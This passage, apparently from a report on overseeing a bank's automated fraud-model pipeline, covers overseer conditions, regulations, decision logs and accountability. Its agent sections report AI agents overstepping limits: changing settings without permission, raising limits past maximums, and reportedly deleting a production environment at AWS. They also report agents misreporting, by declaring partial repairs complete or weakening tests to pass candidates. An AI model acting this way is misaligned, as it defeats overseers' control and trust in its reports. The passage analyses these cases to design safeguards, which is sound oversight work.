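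- **Fitting intentions:** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. The conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument and don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, but they are useful for finding the weak point in a particular job. Suppose an alarm wakes the bank's on-call engineer at 3 a.m. because a fraud model is blocking four times its usual share of payments.

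Her causal power depends on a working stop button, the right access permissions and authority to act without calling a manager, details that a chart of responsibilities leaves out. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. A one-hour window to veto a promotion is a pseudo-option if it opens at 2 a.m. and no alert wakes her. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. The finding is about perceptions, not performance, but a bank that gives its engineers only nominal control shouldn't count on them to feel responsible.

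Epistemic access is harder. She knows the servers well but little about fraud, and the newest reliable figures on accuracy are three weeks old. But she needs only three facts to apply the bank's switch-off rule: how far the share is above normal, how long ago the rollback was, and whether the holiday sales have just begun. A good alert would show all three on one screen, along with what changed that night and which earlier version is safe to restore. Deciding whether a new type of model is sound takes far more knowledge than any alert could supply.

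The person on call loses self-control when she is too tired at night. Sterz and colleagues give severe lack of sleep as one example of how this happens, along with work so dull that the mind wanders. Training can teach her to notice that she is too tired to think clearly, but it can't make her less tired. The bank should limit how many nights in a row she is on call, and pass the alarm to a colleague if she doesn't respond within a few minutes.

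She probably has good intentions, but the bank can weaken them. People who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overruling a system may fail to step in when they should. The bank tolerates false alarms to prevent this hesitation. It could also have the pipeline draft the report, and require a short explanation when she lets an alarm pass, too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, which is another reason not to give anyone a job that consists only of clicking "approve".

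By these conditions, the engineer at 3 a.m. can oversee emergency stops effectively but promotions poorly, so the bank should leave questions that need judgement for the morning.

### How many models can one person oversee?

If every sound candidate passes the promotion test, 11,826 candidates a year reach a reviewer. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 2,960 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. The bank can afford two people, but about 32 candidates arrive in a burst each night, and one person would need eight hours to review them all. Finishing within two hours would take four reviewers every night.

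Reviewing a random sample takes much less time. Sampling one promotion in 20 means 591 reviews a year, or 148 hours, and the reviewer can do them during the day, once the labels have arrived. Because she can see the outcomes, she is also less likely to miss a bad promotion. But the sample would contain only about seven bad promotions, so after a year the bank could tell only that the true rate is between 0.5% and 2.4%. It would need several years, or a larger sample, to detect a modest change.

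Robotics researchers have a formula for a related problem. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can control at once. If a robot works acceptably without attention for a time N, and then needs the operator for a time I, the fan-out is

FO = (N + I) / I

If each robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one operator can handle five robots, which is a fan-out of five. The operator helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. If a fraud model runs acceptably for a day and then needs 15 minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of (1,440 + 15) / 15 = 97. One person could apparently look after all 40 models and have most of the day free.

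The analogy fails when many models need help at once. The formula assumes that requests for help are spread out, but the bank's 40 models share a data feed, so one fault can affect them all. If the engineer deals with them one by one, the last model waits nine hours and 45 minutes, and the 40 models wait a combined 195 hours. At $2,000 per model per hour, that costs $390,000. A single control that rolls back every model on the feed would help more than a faster engineer.

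N is also unknown, because a model that misses a new kind of fraud looks healthy for three weeks, whereas a robot that has stopped moving is easy to spot. The value of I has to include the time the engineer needs to wake up, open the right screens and understand what has happened. Mary Cummings and colleagues later made the formula more realistic by including the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator, but this doesn't solve the problem of shared faults. The bank should decide how many people to have on call by rehearsing its worst shared fault, since an average night gives little indication of how many people that fault would require.

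### Laws that assign oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

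These duties don't yet apply, and they will probably never cover the bank's fraud models, but they are a reasonable checklist. Of the four conditions, Article 14 mainly covers power and knowledge, with little on tiredness or incentives. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must do without addressing whether they realistically can. The Article also applies to each high-risk system separately, so a firm with 40 of them could comply for every one without naming anyone to watch the promotion rule they share.

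Financial regulators have gone further in assigning decisions to particular people. For investment firms that trade by algorithm, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. Before deployment, the firm must limit the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

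The same regulation separates the people who run an algorithm from those who check it. The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time, and their alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Once a year, the risk function writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, also examine the report.

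A bank could copy most of this for fraud models. The designated person would be a named approver for new types of model, and the limits would resemble the ceiling of a tenth of payments. But the term "substantial update" is unclear for a firm that retrains every night, because it has to decide whether each retrained model counts as one. SR 26-2 leaves banks with much the same question, and the bank's limit on total change from the original version is a clearer test.

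In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with access to a stock exchange. A broker must keep its risk controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The chief executive can't personally judge a promotion test or a trading router, so the certification is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. But it gives the person who controls the budget a reason to ask for those reports. Certification can also be a mere formality. Knight Capital's certificate didn't state that the firm's controls complied with the rule, and the SEC counted this among the firm's violations.

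### Who does what at the bank

The table below separates the people who set each rule, those who carry it out, those who challenge it and those who can stop it. A small bank could let its model developers take turns on call, but it should not let the pipeline owner double as an independent reviewer, because the same person would then propose and approve the rules. Because the independent reviewers approve most of the rules, the outside auditor's main job here is to check the reviewers.

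| Decision | Who sets the rule | Who carries it out | Who challenges it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a nightly candidate | The pipeline owner proposes the test and limits, and the independent reviewers approve them. | The pipeline | An independent reviewer checks one promotion in 20 once the labels arrive. | Any on-call engineer |
| Promote a new type of model, or raise its share of payments | The pipeline owner proposes the conditions, and the independent reviewers approve them. | The developer submits the model, an independent reviewer approves it, and the pipeline installs it. | A second independent reviewer compares the results with the developer's claims. | Any on-call engineer |
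| Change the routing of payments, a blocking score or a shared feature | The pipeline owner, after consulting the change committee | Engineers, once the pipeline owner has approved the change | The independent reviewers, and any team that uses the scores | Any on-call engineer |
| Roll back or switch off a model | The pipeline owner proposes the triggers, and the independent reviewers approve them. | The pipeline rolls back. The on-call engineer can also roll back or switch a model off. | The independent reviewers, after each incident | The on-call engineer can halt further automatic rollbacks. |
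| Restart after a manual stop | The pipeline owner proposes the conditions, and the independent reviewers approve them. | The on-call engineer, with a second person who didn't order the stop | The independent reviewers, after each incident | Either of the two people, by refusing |
| Change a decision rule, a cap or this table | The pipeline owner proposes the change, and the independent reviewers approve it. A senior executive sets the total loss the bank will accept. | Engineers install the approved version. | The outside auditor, once a year | The independent reviewers can suspend the pre-approved range, and the senior executive can close the pipeline. |

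## Overseeing pipelines run by AI agents

The bank's independent experts can read a promotion threshold, replay last year's promotions with it, and predict what it will do tomorrow. They could do little of this if an AI agent made the decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) explain in *Agent-Native Applications* that programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent works out its actions as it runs, including in situations that nobody listed. The bank's list of ten kinds of decision would therefore be incomplete. For example, it omits deleting old payment records, which an agent might do to free up space when repairing a slow fraud model.

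An agent can also act differently on the same input. Suppose it wrongly promotes a certain kind of candidate model one time in ten (illustrative, like all the bank's figures in this section). It will pass a single test of that case 90% of the time. If the bank runs the case 20 times, it has an 88% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, the bank needs 299 runs without a mistake, and the result applies only to the version of the agent and the instructions it tested.

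An agent may also write the candidate model's code, the test and the report on the result. If the candidate fails, the agent could get it promoted by improving it, weakening the test or describing the failure as minor. A person who reads only the report couldn't tell which it did. American guidance for banks excludes agentic AI, so banks have to design their own controls.

### Meta's agent for advertising models

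Meta has dozens of models that rank advertisements, and a senior engineer needs days to weeks to try one idea on one of them, so most combinations of model and idea are never tried. Gao and colleagues therefore built A-MLE, Meta's agent for improving these models. A-MLE works through five stages, and an engineer makes a decision at the end of most of them.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the engineer decides |
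|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Reads the model's settings, results and past experiments, and proposes techniques to try | Whether to approve a proposal or substitute another |
| Exploration strategy | Plans a series of experiments within a computing budget | Whether to accept the plan and the budget |
| Experiment execution | Edits a separate copy of the code, tests it, and trains the model | Whether the results and the statistical analysis are sound |
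| Result analysis | Compares the results with the current baseline, repeats noisy runs, and writes a proposal | What to revise before the proposal goes to the standard review |
| Shared knowledge | Records what worked in files that the agent reads when it works on other models | No separate checkpoint, although people can review the files like code |

Gao and colleagues argue that the checkpoints limit the damage from any one decision. As an example, they describe catching a call to a nonexistent function before training starts. But their list includes no review by an engineer between the code edit and the training run, so it is automated checks that catch this kind of mistake. The last row of the table deserves more attention than it gets, because a wrong conclusion in the shared files could influence experiments on many models. At the bank, this risk would be a reason to require approval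 for each new entry.

The paper measures completed experiments per engineer-week, the share of training runs that finish without human help, the share of proposals that reviewers accept without rework, the variety of techniques tried, and accuracy on stored data. It reports that the agent completed several times as many experiments as engineers did and that reviewers accepted its proposals much more often, but it gives no figures for either. For one experimental model, prediction error fell by 0.44% when the agent tested a single idea and by 2.56% when it combined ideas from several sources. All these results come from stored data, so they don't show that the changes helped on live traffic.

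The acceptance rate is the weakest of these measures for judging oversight. Reviewers praised the agent's statistical analysis, its breakdown of results by segment and its clear account of failed experiments. Those are good reasons to accept a proposal, but reviewers are also more likely to accept a wrong proposal when it is well written. Meta could check whether this is happening by tracking accepted proposals after launch and comparing their results with those of engineers' proposals.

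The agent sometimes advanced a candidate based on a single run when the results varied enough to require another. A rule that automatically repeated noisy runs reduced this problem considerably. Gao and colleagues conclude that reliability depends less on how well the language model reasons than on the software and tests around it.

The choice of language model still matters. When the researchers kept the tools and instructions the same and changed only the model, some models couldn't run the process at all. They invented job IDs or didn't wait for training to finish. Among the capable models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 explored more boldly than Anthropic's Sonnet models under ordinary instructions. Under stressful, competitive instructions, Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its gains. Newer models have replaced these,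 but a bank should treat any new language model or change to the instructions as a new decision rule that needs fresh approval.

### Agents that repair running systems

A-MLE works on copies, but an agent that repairs live systems can do harm much faster. Researchers published several tests of such agents in 2026. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in a live system, and their results differed by up to 40% depending on the kind of failure. A later paper on a harder test reports that the best agents diagnosed 72.6% of the SREGym problems and fixed 78.5%.

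*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests more strictly whether a repair works. An agent gets an hour to fix a broken business application that is handling simulated traffic. After the agent stops, software measures errors and delays for three more minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. The agent can't see these checks, and no language model is used in the scoring.

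The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its attempts. Averaged over all settings for how long a model reasons, Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest models passed 26%. Across eight models, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

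Agents often failed after finding the right solution. In 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with usable records, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these attempts passed. Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed because the system had not recovered when the agent stopped. In many of these cases, the fault had left duplicate records or a backlog that the repair didn't remove. Another 329 failed a safety check. Some agents set a limit correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

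The experiment also shows why an agent's own report is poor evidence that a repair worked. On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 attempts, and declared the work complete in 549 of them. In 448 failed attempts, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change, and most of these changes affected a different part of the system from the fault. The bank should therefore use separate software to determine whether a repair worked, by monitoring real payments and restarting the repaired service.

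These figures come from only 20 tasks, 13 of them in the same application, with three attempts per task at each setting. The paper doesn't compare agents with people on these tasks, but it cites another benchmark on database repair in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method 17.9%.

Agents did far worse when faults kept arriving. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, injected about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, with an average of about six active at once. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes, an agent could read the alerts and act. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, *b* is 1 if it found the cause, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. All three are otherwise 0. The score is

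100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

where *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action at any point, which halves the score. An agent can score almost 67 without repairing anything.

The best of the ten methods combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one call to a language model in each round. It scored 41.3, and about 26 of those points came from linking faults to alerts. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

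Four methods left users with 24% to 50% more disruption than doing nothing would have caused when they used the language model Kimi K2.5, but reduced disruption when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. As faults accumulated, the agents mainly wrote more reports. One agent went from about 13 reports per round to 152 but still rarely acted. An engineer on duty who received that many reports would soon stop reading them.

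The 2.4% may understate how well the best current agents would handle a busy night, because Tian and colleagues spent less than $8 per run, used cheaper models than Astra or Opus 5.5, and chose a much higher fault rate than a typical production system has. But neither paper tested a machine learning pipeline, where a repair may look successful for three weeks until the labels arrive. The results support letting an agent at the bank investigate a fault and suggest a cause, but give much less support for letting it choose the repair.

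### The AWS interruption in December 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption in December 2025 that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The company and the press disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes, that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it.

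Amazon's public reply blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company wrote that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the event. It argued that the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

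The Financial Times reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this incident had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

If the press account is right, the people most responsible are those who decided to give an agent an operator's permissions and let it act without a second approval. Amazon's account shifts attention to whoever configured the role, but the company doesn't identify that person in its post. The phrase "user error" suggests it was the engineer who ran Kiro. But if the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, someone else may have granted them, and whoever was supposed to check permissions missed the problem.

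The two accounts are compatible on the point that matters most to the bank, which is that the agent could do more than it should have been able to, and AWS added a second person's review only afterwards. According to The Decoder, these new safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. The safeguards are weak evidence about the cause, because companies also add them after purely human mistakes. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but this does not show that a person would have. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, without giving figures.

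A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail system. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that about 335 systems were affected and describes the measures as a 90-day reset.

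Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In a post that month, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake affect more than it should have.

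The reported rule might not have prevented that incident even if Amazon had introduced it, because a person made the change and a reviewer would have known about the AI tool only if the engineer mentioned it. A bank should instead base its approval rules on what a change affects, so a new blocking score needs approval whether the idea came from an engineer, an agent or an old wiki page.

### Permissions for the bank's agents

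Suppose the bank introduces one agent that builds candidate models and another that investigates faults. Each needs its own identity, so that the records show which agent acted and the bank can withdraw one agent's permissions without affecting anyone else's. Neither should use an engineer's account, because an engineer may have many permissions that the agent's task doesn't require.

The limits also have to work if the agent ignores its instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose specifying an agent's permitted behaviour and having separate software enforce it. One component checks and records each interaction, and another controls how the agents, their tools and their permissions may change. SRE-Marathon has a simpler version that checks the target of every action and limits the number of actions per round. None of its agents attempted a forbidden action, but up to 35% of one agent's actions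 fell outside the services that the fault had affected. Because a list of forbidden actions would not have stopped these, the bank should list what each agent may do and have the software refuse everything else.

| | Building agent | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Training data, model code and development scores | Monitoring data, logs and recent changes |
| What it can change alone | A separate copy of the code | It can pause promotions or restore a version already marked as safe. |
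| What it can only propose | New features, new types of model and changes to the pipeline | Any other repair |
| What it can't change | The promotion test, thresholds, limits and logs | The promotion test, thresholds, limits and logs |
| Hourly limit | A fixed amount of computing time | Two changes to live models |
| Who answers for its permissions | The head of model development | The pipeline owner |

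Like the bank's engineers, the building agent should learn only whether its candidate passed the promotion test. It can write new tests for its own use, but these don't count towards promotion. No agent may approve its own change or have a second agent that it started approve it. The second agent gets no more permissions than the first had, and the same named person answers for both.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to repair its 40 models, and the agent starts restoring the wrong versions. Each wrong version costs the bank $2,000 an hour, and the engineer on duty takes an hour to respond. Without a limit on how many models the agent can change per hour, it could change all 40 within minutes and cost the bank about $80,000 before she responds. With a limit of two, the bank would lose at most $4,000 in that hour. The limit could delay repairs if a broken data feed damaged all 40 models at once,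 so the bank should keep its ordinary automatic rollback, which doesn't depend on the agent. The bank should also limit how many alerts the agent can send and combine the rest into one summary.

The repair agent may act alone only when the bank has tested how to reverse the action. Pausing promotions and restoring an older model qualify if the bank has rehearsed them. Deleting an environment doesn't qualify unless someone has recently rebuilt it from a backup and checked the result. For each action, the agent should have to give the command that reverses it, and separate software should confirm that the command is on an approved list. Like any rollback, reversing an action restores the system but doesn't undo the harm from payments it refused in the meantime.

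Each delegation should state who granted it, what it covers and when it ends. Like the bank's other permissions, it should lapse when the agent's language model, instructions or tools change. A good record can justify wider permission, as with graduated autonomy, but the person who grants it has to sign again.

### Can a second AI agent check the first?

The bank could ask another agent to review each candidate. That would be quick and cheap, and the reviewer wouldn't suffer from approval fatigue. But if both agents use the same language model, the reviewer may miss a mistake for the same reason that the first agent made it.

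Suppose the building agent submits 100 faulty candidates. If a share *s* of the faults lies in a blind spot that both agents have, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the others, the share that gets through is

s + (1 − s) × m

When *m* is 10% and the agents have no common blind spots, the reviewer lets 10 faulty candidates through. When *s* is 30%, it lets 37 through. Adding another reviewer with the same blind spots only reduces this to about 31, although the bank's records would show that two reviewers had approved each candidate.

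A reviewer based on another company's model will probably have different blind spots from the agent it reviews. In Fu and colleagues' Incident-Arena, the two GPT-6 models ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures. Five others, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, more often failed by changing things they shouldn't have. This evidence is indirect, because Incident-Arena tested repair, not review, and most of the models ran in different software.

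Different models may still have learned from much of the same public text, and the information they receive during a task may matter even more. If the outdated page in Amazon's wiki had misled one agent, a reviewer that consulted the same page could easily have agreed with that agent, even if it used a different model. The bank's reviewing agent should therefore get its evidence separately, for example by recalculating the results from the raw payments without seeing the first agent's report.

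The bank can measure how independent the reviewer is. It can collect 50 faults that the building agent made and failed to notice, mix them with 50 faults that people made, and count how many of each the reviewer catches. If it catches 40 of the human faults but only 20 of the agent's, the two agents probably share blind spots. The agent's faults might simply be harder to find, so human reviewers should examine the same 100 cases. If the humans catch both kinds equally often, difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

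Even a reviewing agent that does well on this test can't replace the bank's independent experts, because it has no standing to get things changed and can't be held accountable for an approval. The bank can still let the agent reject candidates, but the agent's approval should never let a candidate skip a check. A correct rejection saves $12,000 and a mistaken one costs $500, so rejections save money overall if more than 4% are correct.

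## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility after a failure

Even with good rules and well-chosen overseers, the hypothetical bank expects about 146 bad promotions a year. After each one, somebody has to find out what happened, and somebody has to answer for it. Both tasks depend on what the pipeline recorded at the time, because by the next night it may have replaced the model. (The bank's figures in this section are again illustrative.)

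### What one decision should leave behind

The pipeline should write a log entry for every promotion, rollback and rejected candidate. The bank needs the entries for rejected candidates to replay last year's decisions with a different threshold. At 20 kilobytes an entry, a year's 14,600 promotion decisions would take up less than 300 megabytes.

The table shows the entry for a candidate model that went live at 3 a.m. and started refusing honest customers. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

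| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace the live version of model 17 with tonight's candidate |
| Time | 11 March. Veto window opened at 2:00 a.m., promotion at 3:00 a.m. |
| Data | Fingerprints of the training files, the 30 daily payment files in the test, and the fraud labels |
| Candidate | Fingerprint of the model file, versions of the training code and settings, feature list 12, blocking score 0.9 |
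| Decision rule | Promotion test, version 7, with a margin of two percentage points |
| Test results | Of 2,000 frauds, the candidate caught 1,590, the live model 1,540 and the original version 1,510. The candidate met all other limits. |
| Exceptions | None |
| Identity that acted | The pipeline's own account |
| Authority | Pre-approved range, version 3, with the names of the pipeline owner who proposed it and the independent reviewer who approved it |
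| People on duty | The on-call engineer's name. The pipeline sent her no alert, and she did not use the veto. |

Few people buy petrol at night, so the monitor did not detect the problem until the morning commute, when the model was blocking four payments in 1,000 instead of one. The pipeline restored the previous version at 9:00 a.m. and wrote a second entry recording the trigger, the version it restored and the result. The failure lasted six hours and cost $12,000, at $2,000 an hour.

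An investigator could reconstruct the failure like this:

1. A driver complains that the bank refused her card. The identifier on her payment leads to the version of model 17 that went live at 3:00 a.m.
2. The investigator compares the entry with the previous night's. The code, settings, features and promotion test are the same, so the data probably changed.
3. On the previous night, the model that was now live had caught 1,600 of 2,000 frauds. This time it caught only 1,540, although 29 of the 30 days of test payments should have been the same. One new day contains about 67 frauds, which could hardly explain a drop of 60.
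4. The fingerprints of all 29 older payment files have changed. The company that supplies the feed had sent three months of payments again, with one petrol chain's amounts in cents instead of dollars.
5. The investigator runs the promotion test again on the earlier files, and the candidate fails.

In the new files, a $40 purchase at the petrol chain appeared as 4,000, and the candidate learned that such amounts were normal there. Live payments still arrived in dollars, so an ordinary purchase looked to the candidate like the tiny payments that thieves use to test stolen cards. In the test files, the thieves' tiny payments looked ordinary to the old model, so it missed them and the candidate seemed better by comparison. The nightly data check found nothing because the chain accounts for only one payment in 200.

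If the pipeline had recorded only the candidate's score, the investigator would have seen a normal passing score. The comparison in step 4 takes seconds, so the pipeline could also run it every night and block all promotions when an old payment file has changed without explanation. The pipeline needs to fingerprint the labels separately from the payment files, because labels change legitimately as customers dispute payments.

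Step 5 works only if the bank has kept the old payments and models, because fingerprints can show that a file has changed but can't restore the earlier version. After an incident, the bank should therefore suspend routine deletion of anything the entry refers to.

### How much to record

An accurate explanation of the faulty model would have been of little use, because it would have shown that small payments at one petrol chain raised the fraud score, but not that a supplier had changed the units. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) make this objection to explanations in general, arguing that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people choose for it or the assumptions they make when they design it.

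Their alternative, reviewability, comes from English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision generally asks whether the process was sound and lawful, and not whether the judges would have decided the same way. Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into four stages that need records:

- **Commissioning:** procurement, the definition of the problem, and the impact assessment
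- **Model building:** data collection, pre-processing, training and testing
- **Decision-making:** deployment, use and consequences
- **Investigation:** audits, and disclosure of information to outsiders

The bank's entry covers the middle two stages fairly well, but it doesn't record who decided to take the test payments from the same feed as the training payments, or why. That decision belongs to commissioning, and the bank may have made it years earlier in a meeting. The authority field should therefore lead to the reasons for the range, the names of its reviewers, and the list of hazards they considered.

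Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because practice often differs from the written procedure. Under the bank's procedure, an engineer can veto each promotion, but the entry shows that nobody told her about this one.

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, because too much information can hide the important part and records about people create privacy risks. A record should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will judge it. A driver whose bank declined her card wants to know why and whether it will happen again, while an auditor needs the complete entry. Cobbe and colleagues set out a framework but don't test it in a working organisation. They also accept that even useful transparency achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on it.

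### Making changes to the record visible

An engineer who fears blame might be tempted to edit an entry. To make this detectable, the pipeline can include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one. If H is the function that calculates fingerprints, the fingerprint of entry n is

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and those of all later entries. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every night. If an engineer then rewrites the log, it will no longer match the auditor's copy, and the engineer will have to explain why.

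Each entry also needs a digital signature to show which account wrote it, though the signature can't identify who acted if several engineers share that account. Some researchers store fingerprints of the entries on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties hold jointly. This could help organisations that don't trust one another, but for a single bank with an auditor it adds cost and little protection.

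None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. Even if the entry for model 17 had had a valid signature and an unbroken chain of fingerprints, the amounts would still have been in cents.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and follow its operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including these, don't apply yet and probably won't cover the bank's fraud models.

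A provider would be unwise to log only predictions, because nightly promotions could add up to a substantial modification, even though Article 12 doesn't mention them. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, which translates the article into engineering terms, recommends versioning data, logging predictions, and giving each training run a unique number so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was produced.

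Even that may leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The last two rows of the bank's entry are meant to fill this gap.

Six months is a short time to keep a pipeline's decision entries, because a fault may take weeks to appear in the labels and an injured person may have years to bring a claim. The bank should keep the entries for as long as anyone could sue over them, but delete the personal data behind them sooner where the law requires it.

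### What 44 studies found

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 papers on how organisations turn principles such as fairness and accountability into working parts of a pipeline. The researchers searched six databases and found 2,590 records, or 2,131 after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 455 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 29 by reading the papers. They added 11 more by following citations and four by checking the 2026 programmes of ten conferences, workshops and tracks.

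Selecting the papers involved a lot of judgement. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two screeners scored 0.43 for abstracts and initially 0.28 for full papers. The screeners settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set.

The 44 studies describe mechanisms that resemble parts of the bank's pipeline. Some mechanisms monitor a model with separate software so that the checks don't slow its predictions. Others use code to enforce legal or safety requirements, blocking a promotion if evidence is missing. A third group links data, code and models by their fingerprints. A few projects build documentation into the tools developers already use, because documents written afterwards soon stop matching the model.

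Many of these studies propose a design or a prototype, and fewer show that it works in long-term real-world use. Practice also seems to lag behind the research. The review cites a study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged training results and system performance, and rarely fairness or privacy measures. Open-source projects may differ from banks, which have regulators to satisfy and don't usually publish their logs, so the study is weak evidence of how common good records are in finance.

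The review's main finding is that current mechanisms rarely connect monitoring signals, the history of data and models, human accountability and evidence of compliance. Human oversight received less attention than auditing, and few studies offered a concrete way to assign responsibility. At the bank, the morning's alarm might be in a monitoring tool, the model's history in a registry, and the reviewer's approval in an email, and an investigator would have to match them by hand. If all three carry the same decision number, she needs only a few minutes to trace a refused card to the person who approved the rule.

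### Many hands, or none?

A complete record identifies everyone who contributed to the bad promotion, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because of the problem of many hands. The supplier that sent the wrong units, the team that accepted the files, and the reviewer who approved the range can each truthfully say that the harm also required someone else's mistake.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discusses this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), along with other barriers to accountability, such as people treating bugs as inevitable and companies claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. The excuse that bugs are inevitable is especially easy to make at the bank, because it has calculated in advance that 1.2% of its promotions will be bad. A manager could dismiss the petrol failure as part of the expected 146. But the expected rate only justifies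 the choice of test, and doesn't excuse a particular fault that someone knew about and could easily have fixed.

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. In his view, makers and operators can't predict what a machine that keeps learning will do, so in some cases it would be unjust to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

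Others deny that the responsibility gap exists, or at least that it is inevitable. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replies that people decide how to design a technology and who answers for it, so any gap would result from their choices. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can demand an explanation from someone, or require them to put things right, even if that person didn't control the outcome.

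The replies to Matthias's argument are more convincing for the bad promotion. The bank's hazard analysis had already listed the possibility that a candidate would go live because its training and test payments came from the same broken feed. People could therefore foresee this kind of failure, even though nobody could have predicted that model 17 would refuse petrol purchases on 11 March. They could also control the test, and together these facts are enough to make somebody answerable. Matthias's argument has more force if an AI agent decides promotions in a way that nobody could anticipate, although a person would still have chosen to give the agent that permission knowing it was unpredictable.

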